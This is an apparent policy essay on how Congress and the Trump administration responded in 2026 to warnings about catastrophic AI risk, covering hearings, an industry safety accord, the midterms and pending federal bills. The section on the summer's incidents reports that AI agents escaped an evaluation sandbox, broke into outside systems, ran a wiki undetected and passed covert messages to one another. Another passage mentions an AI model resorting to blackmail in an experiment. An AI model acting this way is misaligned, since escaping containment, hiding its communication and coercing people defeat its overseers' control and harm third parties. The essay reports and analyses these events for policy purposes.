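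Others raised more specific issues. Neal Dunn brought up a recent experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail. Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that does AI research, and Ro Khanna asked about independent safety checks. Raja Krishnamoorthi said that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, "until we know it's safe".

*Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, describes this level of awareness as unthinkable only months earlier. Its author thought the new interest would last longer than the interest in spring 2023 had, but admitted this might be wishful thinking.

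Members of this committee seemed to know more about AI risk than senators had two years before. In 2023 Senator Blumenthal read out Altman's warning about the end of humanity and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Tokuda's questions showed an understanding that the risk went beyond jobs, though an aide may have written them. The subject of the hearing may also have made it easier for members to talk about losing control of AI. A Republican who would feel foolish warning about losing control of American AI can comfortably warn that Beijing might lose control of its own.

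But this was one committee, and it had chosen to hear from a witness worried about superintelligence. In the week of the hearing, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Six months later, *What Washington Says About AGI* found only about 20 members of Congress who seemed to take AGI seriously, or about one in 27.

### Mythos and the summer's incidents

When Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026, members of Congress had a warning about a system that already existed, whereas the 2023 statement was about future ones. Anthropic was also giving up sales by not releasing it. The House members who worried about Mythos at that month's roundtable could do so without an opinion on superintelligence, because they only had to believe that dangerous people might get hold of a program that is very good at hacking.

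The administration's next steps addressed that kind of danger. In June President Trump signed the order suggesting that companies share new models with the government before release, and in early August the government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models. According to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, the scope of the review remained unclear and industry observers doubted its force. The only evidence here that Mythos led to both measures is the order of events.

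On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. During an evaluation, they had broken out of a test environment, connected to the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. A television report, WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026), described thousands of autonomous agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, and one model can run as many agents at once, so some accounts mention one model and others thousands of agents.

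More came out over the following weeks. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki for two months. No monitoring system caught this, and two outside researchers found it by searching the internet. In September, six research groups said the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites to pass messages to one another.

These incidents bear directly on whether developers can keep control of their systems. Legislators no longer had to imagine an AI system escaping a test, because it had happened. The German wiki also undermined the common reassurance that a company would quickly notice an escape. Together, the incidents made it much harder to dismiss one step in the argument for extinction risk, that a system might escape and remain unnoticed. They do not show that AI could cause extinction, since nobody died and the agents eventually lost their access.

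### Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on Tuesday 8 September. He wrote that the people who build AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had been at Anthropic for only four months, but eNCA reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, which matters for how much inside knowledge a legislator should credit him with. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (Kanchwala, 2026), he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and wanted AI companies to coordinate instead of settling safety questions among themselves in private.

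Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years".

Coxon's claim was about what developers believe, and Hubinger and Marks are good evidence for it. Whether the belief is true is a separate question, and none of the three gave a probability in the posts that reached Congress. Unlike the 2023 statement, Coxon did give a date, the end of the decade, which was about four years away. Some reports were less exact. Solender wrote of a warning that AI could end humanity "in the next decade", and The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reported Coxon as saying "within a decade". A member of Congress who relied on those reports might have thought there was more than twice as much time.

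Members of Congress responded quickly. Solender reported that dozens had called for urgent action by 11 September, most of them Democrats and a handful Republicans. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times, 2026) described lawmakers "on both sides of the aisle" with new proposals, which is true but makes the response sound more balanced than it was.

Members of Congress wanted quite different things. Ted Lieu promoted a bill that would require developers to build in a "kill switch". Bernie Sanders said that he and a House colleague would soon propose a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Moran, who had asked about automated AI research in 2025, now wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, proposed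 a select committee, which some members privately disliked because it might take work from their own committees.

House leaders were in less of a hurry. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers and gave no sign of a broader effort. On CNN on 13 September, he argued that if Congress rushed into emergency regulation, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted members to sit down with AI executives instead. The House had four days of business left before it recessed for the election campaign. Its Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said lawmakers needed to "act urgently", but he had not decided whether to set up the select committee if his party won.

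Senate leaders were more active. According to a Reuters report cited by The Korea Daily, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, was already drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. On 14 September Schumer, by then the minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. "Warning bells are ringing louder than they ever have," he said. He had also arranged a classified briefing for senators in 2023, but on a less urgent subject.

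Sanders scheduled his own private briefing for 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. None of the speakers came from an AI company. The Next Web writes that the three had no direct stake in how AI rules are written. That is true financially, but Tegmark's institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so he is an advocate as well as an expert.

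It is hard to say how much of this worry was new. Lieu had signed the 2023 statement, and Sanders had already written to three AI chief executives asking them to stop building. For them, September was a chance to press for what they already wanted. Luna may have changed her mind when she called for a special session, or she may have held the same view for months without a good occasion to voice it. Comparing the members who spoke up that week with the 21 on January's list would show how far the concern had spread beyond those who already took AGI seriously.

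### Why September 2026 and not May 2023

In 2023 hundreds of experts and executives, including the heads of three leading laboratories, publicly ranked AI alongside nuclear war as a risk, and Congress responded by holding meetings. Members have not systematically explained why a resignation in 2026 caused so much more alarm, so any explanation is partly conjecture.

Members may have found the messengers more convincing. Coxon gave up his equity, and his former colleagues backed him while still working for the company. On 12 September, as eNCA reported, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to advance their models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said within hours that they agreed. In 2023 the chief executives had called reducing the risk of extinction a priority without offering to slow down. A chief executive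 who suggests slowing his own business is harder to accuse of hype, though he gives up nothing until he slows down.

But insiders had spoken out before. Hinton left Google to speak freely in 2023, and several of OpenAI's safety researchers resigned in the years after. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) described Coxon's post as part of "a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry". If warnings from insiders were enough, one of the earlier ones should have had a similar effect.

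The summer's incidents are a better explanation because they match what members said and asked about. Lieu said that people "have to be able to turn off AI systems or agents that go rogue". Hawley sent OpenAI questions about Hugging Face. Schumer asked about frontier model testing and the danger of AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure. If only Coxon's prediction had moved members, they would probably have asked more about extinction and less about hacking.

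However, the incidents do not explain the timing. OpenAI had disclosed the attack seven weeks before Coxon resigned, and Hawley, one of the most active senators on AI, did not write to Altman about it until September. The summer recess can't fully account for the delay, because Congress was still away when Coxon posted and members responded anyway. Perhaps the incidents made the danger believable and Coxon's post gave members a reason to speak about it that week, though other explanations would also fit the dates.

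The approaching election is a third possible explanation. Coxon resigned eight weeks before the midterms, while the 2023 statement came 17 months before a federal election. Democrats used the issue against Republicans, who Joe Morelle said "should be ashamed" of having done nothing. Several Democrats described AI as an issue for the next Congress, when they hoped to have a majority. Electoral advantage could explain why most of the alarmed members were Democrats. It explains the alarm of Luna and Hawley less well, because they were making trouble for their own party's leaders.

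Members could also see for themselves how much AI had improved. In 2023 a sceptical senator could try ChatGPT, watch it invent a court case and conclude that superintelligence was a long way off. That conclusion was much harder to reach in 2026. This progress can explain why members were ready to listen, but it was too gradual to explain why the reaction came within a week. Americans also watched the same progress and, in Pew's surveys, became hardly more concerned, which is another reason to doubt how much progress explains.

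The difference from 2023 may also be smaller than it looks. The warnings that year led to hearings, classified briefings and nine forums, while those of September 2026 led to statements, a private briefing and draft bills. In both years Congress paid attention but had not passed a law by the end of autumn. However, more members were clearly willing in 2026 to talk about human extinction in public without treating it as a joke or a metaphor.

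### The Pentagon and the president

Officials in the executive branch at first dismissed Coxon's warnings. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence industry conference that the warnings were little more than a fear of data centers and of change, put into well-crafted tweets. He thought competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could deal with the risks.

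Michael was not a neutral judge of Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and Michael said his department had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. The dispute doesn't make him wrong, but his remedy of more competition would worsen the problem Coxon complained about, which was that companies were racing one another to build systems that improve themselves.

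Trump went further on 14 September, when he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). The same day, he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Fifteen days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety agreement in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page document as deliberately light-touch. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and it mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. "Super Intelligence" in the Accord's name means AI in general, because Trump had ordered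 federal agencies the same day to use that term for all AI.

Two of the promises are more specific. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, independent auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the companies would try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second promise is plainly a response to the events of the summer. The first concerns the alignment problem, the unsolved problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, though it sounds like ordinary quality control. An auditor can check whether a company ran its tests and acted on the results, but would struggle to certify that a very capable model has the aims its makers wanted.

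The people at the table described the agreement differently. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, internal controls had already failed once at one signatory, and the Accord's value depends mostly on its outside auditors.

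Trump could sign it and still think that talk of human extinction is a hoax, because he could want AI companies to stop their products from breaking into other firms' computers either way. He also had political reasons to act. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and Republicans faced an election in five weeks. Trump was on good terms with several of the companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee that supports Trump. Because the companies had accepted the agreement, he could respond to public worry without forcing anything on them.

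At the White House, Trump also said that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools and would soon name someone to lead AI policy. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). Less than three weeks after the "hoax" remark, AI risk was part of a senior official's job. That may matter more than anything Trump said, because an official with a staff and a deadline has to produce something.

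### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats won both the Senate and the House on 3 November. *The Trump obliteration* (Allen, 2026) cites an estimate that they won by an average of about 13 percentage points nationally. They will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump keeps his veto (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial contests, according to an analysis cited in a Semafor article that Merchant (2026) quotes in *A generative election*. But Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that when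 Republican pollster Brent Buchanan's firm asked people what had driven their vote, Buchanan found that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent."

The two accounts are compatible if AI was a minor reason for many voters and the main reason for very few. Even if every voter in Buchanan's 1% had switched from the Republicans to the Democrats because of AI, the margin would have moved by only two points. A shift that small could not have produced the national victory, but it could decide a very close race, such as the Senate contest in Mississippi, where 43 votes separated the candidates on the morning after the election.

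In 41 local ballot contests over data centers, however, the side opposing development won 40. Respondents to Buchanan's poll also put AI companies and data centers, alongside health insurers and drug companies, among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, thought the voters he heard from weren't angry about any one thing that AI was doing, but felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". A new member of Congress who has listened to such voters may be determined to act on AI without having heard anything about alignment.

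The money spent on AI in the campaign is also hard to interpret. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Super PACs can spend without limit on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation, and its main donors include Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

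Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race in the general election. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that the industry's groups had failed while the safety groups "won big", and that members of Congress would now be less afraid of the industry. The claim about fear may be true, since fear depends on what members believe about the result. But most Republicans in close races lost, including most of those whom either network supported. Public First also lost a Democratic primary in June, when it spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah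 Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

If the newly elected Congress is more worried about AI than the old one, much of the difference may come from new members replacing old ones rather than from members changing their minds. Researchers who want to know whether briefings, incidents or warnings persuade politicians will have to look separately at those who served in both Congresses. The new members may also disagree with one another. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the pressure to deliver results on AI to divide them, because many different kinds of Democrat won.

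### From guardrails to deadlines

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). This was a change from September, when he thought a clever president was a sufficient guardrail. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

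These remarks are consistent if Trump uses "guardrails" and "regulation" to mean different things. He seems to accept safeguards that companies agree to and to reject rules that a government could enforce against them, and the Accord fits that position. He has moved from denying that AI needs safeguards to accepting voluntary ones, but the published remarks do not show that he now thinks AI could escape human control, since "bad elements" could mean hackers, deepfakes or job losses.

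The White House set a deadline for AI companies after the November election, which is evidence against the cynical view that Trump wanted the Accord only to have something to show voters. It would have had no need to do so if it had lost interest after the vote. On 3 December it said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Earlier reports listed xAI, another of Musk's companies, in place of SpaceX.

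The companies have to choose their auditors a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards on internal controls, which those auditors might apply. The companies will presumably also pay the auditors. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but the law sets their duties and a regulator can punish them. The Accord imposes neither constraint on AI auditors. California has begun to fill this gap with a law that sets criteria and rules for independent auditors of AI products, as The Korea Daily reported in September.

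## What stands between concern and legislation

By early December 2026 six AI companies had agreed to hire outside auditors, but Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI. Lack of concern can't fully explain this. In an early edition of Punchbowl News' survey of senior congressional staff, 63% said the member they worked for thought it important to prioritise legislation on the risks of AI, but only 13% expected Congress to pass AI regulation that year. The edition is undated but probably from 2023 or early 2024, because it included questions about pending Ukraine funding and renewing the Federal Aviation Administration's powers.

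In April 2026, 11% of staff thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass before that Congress ended. Staff had not necessarily become more pessimistic since the early edition, because the question had changed. "AI regulation" could mean one narrow rule about deepfakes, while a federal framework sounds comprehensive. Democratic staff were slightly more hopeful in the early edition (16% against 11%), but Republican staff were more hopeful in 2026 (18% against 5%). Punchbowl News did not report how many people answered, so these gaps may be due to chance. But the wording may also explain the reversal, since by 2026 many Republicans used "framework" to mean replacing state laws with one national standard, as their president wanted.

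Many staff expected Congress to pass some technology laws. In the same 2026 survey, 43% expected protections for children online to pass, and 37% expected rules for cryptocurrency markets to pass.

### How a new issue becomes partisan

AI was not a very partisan issue at first. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff combined a survey of American state legislators with four case studies to find out why, and what might change that. They emailed the survey to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, as a follow-up to the experiment that used stories and expert information. By early 2022, 129 offices in 44 states had answered, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

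The two parties agreed on general statements. Of all respondents, 96% supported careful management of AI, and 65% said it was better to start regulating now than to wait. When asked to choose between two views, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than a problem that would be easy to address.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what government should do. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most other Republicans preferred a less formal kind of oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of increasing the government's own expertise in AI.

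The survey is better evidence of where the parties disagree than of where they agree. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, chance could produce a gap of up to about 18 points between the parties, and the gaps on formal regulation and government expertise are larger. But where Jacobson and colleagues found no significant difference, as on whether to start regulating now, the parties could still have differed by ten points or more. Legislators who answer an email about AI are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

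The case studies covered laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022. Jacobson and colleagues used them to illustrate four triggers that can turn a new issue partisan:

1. **How people define the problem.** Idaho legislators debated a bill on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied it. The Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed its evidence. After he dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free from bias, the bill passed unanimously.
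2. **Which policy tool they choose.** In 2019 Illinois required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. Both parties supported it. Two years later, an amendment made some employers report applicants' race and ethnicity. It had no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.
3. **Who takes part.** When Colorado considered a law on discrimination in insurance pricing in 2021, ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for large exemptions, twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote.
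4. **Which policy area they attach it to.** A year later, Colorado paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. Republicans split on the bill, which was about education as well as policing. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it.

Colorado's facial recognition law divided the parties less than its insurance law did, even though it was much stricter. The insurance law relied on companies to test themselves and report on their own conduct. Strict regulation therefore doesn't always produce a partisan divide. But the two debates also differed in their witnesses, their policy area and how people defined the problem, so comparing them can't show what contributed most to the partisan divide.

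Businesses can also push Republicans towards regulation. The head of the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail bonds, was central to drafting the Idaho law. Those companies lose customers when courts release defendants without bail, so they had a commercial reason to want limits on software that helps courts do it.

Jacobson and colleagues suspect that early agreement on AI was partly a "pseudo-consensus". The two parties might have voted for the same weak rule for different reasons, Democrats as a first step toward further regulation and Republicans to prevent it. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only bills that passed, so they would have missed any that partisan conflict had blocked.

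### Whether the triggers fit catastrophic risk

Nobody in the study voted on loss of control. It seems a good candidate for bipartisan agreement because it is a new problem that is not associated with either party. Events in 2026 partly confirm this. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to require a shutdown capability in powerful AI systems. In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

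A president can change how people define the problem. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI at the United Nations that month. A Republican who hears loss of control described as a safety problem may support a rule against it, but may be much less willing to if it has become a dispute about national sovereignty.

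The second trigger, the choice of policy tool, explains the White House Accord well, because the Accord is voluntary and many Republicans prefer informal oversight. The choice of tool doesn't explain why Ted Cruz and John Thune, two senior Republican senators, were drafting a stricter bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Cruz said the bill was about catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. Perhaps Republicans who dislike regulating business will accept a strong government role when the danger sounds like a weapons threat.

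The prediction about witnesses is harder to apply. Republican state legislators ranked private companies as much more important to listen to than Democrats did, but in 2026 the companies disagreed with one another, so a Republican who wanted to follow business would have had to choose a side. OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory safety requirements, while investors and OpenAI's own president were funding a campaign network that wanted light rules.

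Opposition to data centers produced alliances that would not be expected from the parties' usual positions. According to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), both Sanders, a left-wing independent senator, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, campaigned against data centers.

The four triggers help explain why politicians who agree on "guardrails" then disagree about a bill, but they are less useful for explaining why Hawley and Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, disagree. Jacobson and colleagues were studying how the two parties diverge, but on catastrophic risk Republicans are divided among themselves.

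### The race with China

The most common argument against slowing AI development is that China would get ahead. In September, Trump said "Whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep the American lead. He was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, because he thought the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

The argument depends on three beliefs: that the first country to build the most advanced AI will gain a large and lasting advantage, that a slowdown would put the American lead at risk, and that the winner will be able to control what it has built. Legislators who warn about loss of control, such as Jill Tokuda and Don Beyer, are challenging the third belief.

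This is a strong reply to anyone who treats winning as the only goal, but it doesn't prove that the United States should slow down alone. Suppose, for example, that if the United States races, it has a 90% chance of building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before China, and that whoever builds it first has a 20% chance of losing control of it. If only the United States slows down, its chance of being first falls to 60%. Its chance of losing control if it is first falls to 5%, but China's stays at 20%. If both slow down, the United States again has a 90% chance of being first, and whichever country is first has a 5% chance of losing control.

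| | US first and in control | China first and in control | Nobody in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US races | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Only the US slows down | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| Both slow down | 85.5% | 9.5% | 5% |

Slowing down alone reduces the chance of losing control by nine percentage points but raises the chance of a Chinese victory by 24 points. With an American victory as the baseline, a legislator should therefore prefer it only if losing control would be more than about 2.7 times as bad as a Chinese victory. A legislator who expects loss of control to mean extinction will easily accept that it is, but one who imagines a rogue program that takes a year to remove may not.

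The result also depends on how much a delay reduces the risk. If slowing down reduced the American risk only from 20% to 15%, losing control would have to be eight times as bad as a Chinese victory to justify the delay. A legislator who wants a slowdown therefore needs some evidence that developers would use the extra time to make their systems safer.

In the example, the best result by far comes from slowing down together, which is why several members of Congress who want a slowdown also want an agreement with China. Sanders urged Trump to work with President Xi Jinping on limits to AI, including a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, asked for "basic inspections and safety standards". But each country might do better by cheating, particularly if it thinks the other is cheating too. Brendan Steinhauser of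 the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, therefore asked for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal.

The need for an international agreement can become an obstacle to a national law. Greg Casar, the House Democrat behind the proposed ban on superintelligence, said that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international deal. This is a serious objection to a long halt, since a pause at home could give China time to catch up, but a much weaker one to incident reporting or a shutdown capability, which need not slow a company down much.

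### Preemption

Legislators who agree on a federal safety standard may still disagree about whether it should preempt, or override, state AI laws. Supporters of preemption say companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. Opponents fear a weak federal law would replace stronger state laws and then stay weak.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget package, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Some of the 99 may still have supported another form of preemption. A senator could oppose blocking state laws without a federal safety standard to replace them, yet support preemption that included one. Senators also have little reason to vote for a provision they can see is about to lose.

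Congress then moved towards narrower versions. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models would also have overridden state laws.

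These drafts offered companies a single set of rules and offered people worried about catastrophic risk federal oversight that did not yet exist. But this kind of bargain is hard to enforce, because state laws would lose their force quickly, while federal oversight would depend on an agency that Congress might later underfund. A legislator who distrusts either the administration or the companies has good reason to ask for the oversight first.

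Caleb Knapp, who lobbies for the Alliance for Secure AI, warned that preempting state laws could block legislation that Congress would otherwise pass. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) said that more than 250 state lawmakers had opposed federal efforts to override their laws. He also doubted that a patchwork of state laws would emerge, because Illinois had built on the efforts of California and New York, and states were beginning to set a national standard on their own. His argument is plausible for existing laws, but a company planning several years ahead can't be sure that later states will follow the same approach.

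Congressional aides seem less divided than the negotiations suggest, but the answer most of them chose in the survey reported by HillFaith could describe almost every proposal. In that survey, 57% favoured a mix of federal and state rules, and only 3% wanted state rules alone. Support for a mix was highest among Republican women, at 77%. The June draft would have left states free to regulate how people use AI, so aides who supported it and aides who opposed it could both have chosen a mix.

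By December the leading proposals had dropped plans to override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Dropping them removes one source of opposition, but also the main thing that many companies and Republicans wanted in return for federal oversight. Obernolte, who led the original version of Trahan's current bill, has not formally joined the revised one, although Trahan says they are still talking. The change on state laws may be the reason, but other changes could also explain it.

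### Committees and floor time

A bill with supporters in both parties can fail without ever getting a floor vote. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). House leaders decide which bills get a vote, and Johnson was planning one only on a narrow bill about data centers. In the Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in the fall of 2025 that would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment. A year later, they were still asking their leaders for a vote on AI.

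A committee chair can also stop a bill by not scheduling it. In March 2026, Sanders introduced a moratorium on new data centers, and the bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs (U.S. Senate, 2026). Democrats will choose the chairs from January. That will help some proposals, but it won't settle which committee should handle them, because AI involves commerce, homeland security, intelligence and consumer protection, and several committees can claim jurisdiction over it.

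A bill's design affects which committees consider it. A bill that creates a regulator in the Commerce Department will probably go to the committees that oversee that department, while one that gives new powers to the Department of Homeland Security will involve different members. Sponsors can therefore design a bill to reach a friendly committee, much as supporters of the Colorado law benefited from linking facial recognition to schools.

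Bill Foster and Lieu want a House select committee on AI. LaCasse reports that it would have subpoena power, but its supporters would have to win over Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI. Those members have a selfish reason to resist, but also a respectable one, since a committee on medical devices may understand a medical AI system better than a new committee would. A select committee would still be valuable for frontier models, because few existing committees have much expertise in them. But most select committees can investigate but can't send bills to the floor, so it might produce better questions without making a law much easier to pass.

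### Campaign money

Spending by AI campaign groups can deter legislators even if it changes no votes, because a member who believes that sponsoring a bill will bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising may decide not to sponsor it. The groups spent $79 million in 2026, an average of about $1.2 million a seat, but a member would be right to worry more about exceptions such as the New York primary that Alex Bores lost.

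The election results give members of Congress mixed reasons to fear political spending on AI. Bores lost despite heavy support from Public First, the safety-backed network. But Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, lost its most expensive competitive race in November. Nobody knows how the candidates would have done without the money, so neither race shows whether it made a difference.

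If the spending deterred members from regulating AI, their actions after the election should show it. Proposals became stricter in the month after the election, which suggests that the money did not deter everyone. But one came from Senator Adam Schiff of California, who does not face re-election until 2030. A better test would compare how many AI bills members opposed by Leading the Future sponsored in 2027 with how many similar members it left alone sponsored. The answer will matter more in the 2028 campaign, when AI spending will far exceed the midterm total, as Irwin's reporting for Transformer suggests in Hashim and colleagues' summary.

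### What the main bills assume about developers

The five most prominent federal proposals differ mainly in which developers' assurances their sponsors will accept. None was law as of 5 December 2026.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | What it takes for granted about developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat); the original was led by Obernolte (Republican) | They can manage the risks if outsiders check their work | Original introduced 23 July; revised version published |
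| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | They should not decide for themselves when a model is safe to release | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Their models may be dangerous before release, and the government should test them itself | Outline published 19 November, then a discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | They may lose control of a system but can still shut it down | Introduced 23 July |
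| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Nobody can safely control superintelligence | Text unveiled 23 September, then without a bill number |

The original FRONTIER Act mainly aimed to make developers' conduct visible. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have required risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that varied by developer size. The revised version would also let the government block dangerous models. But Hashim and colleagues describe this version as the least prescriptive of the three newest proposals, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. An auditor could report that a company had followed its own safety plan, but could not fail the company because the plan was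 bad.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model (Targeted News Service, 3 December). As under FRONTIER, independent organisations would do the testing instead of the government. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had compared AI with social media, which Congress left to regulate itself. He said he had been hearing about an existential threat from AI "for years", and he praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies.

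Requiring a licence to release a model addresses only part of the problem, because a model can cause harm before its release is even considered. OpenAI's models, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The SAFE AI draft would address this more directly by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. But a model could also escape from a government test that was badly isolated.

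The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, said the aim was for Americans' safety never to depend "on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said more gently that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework".

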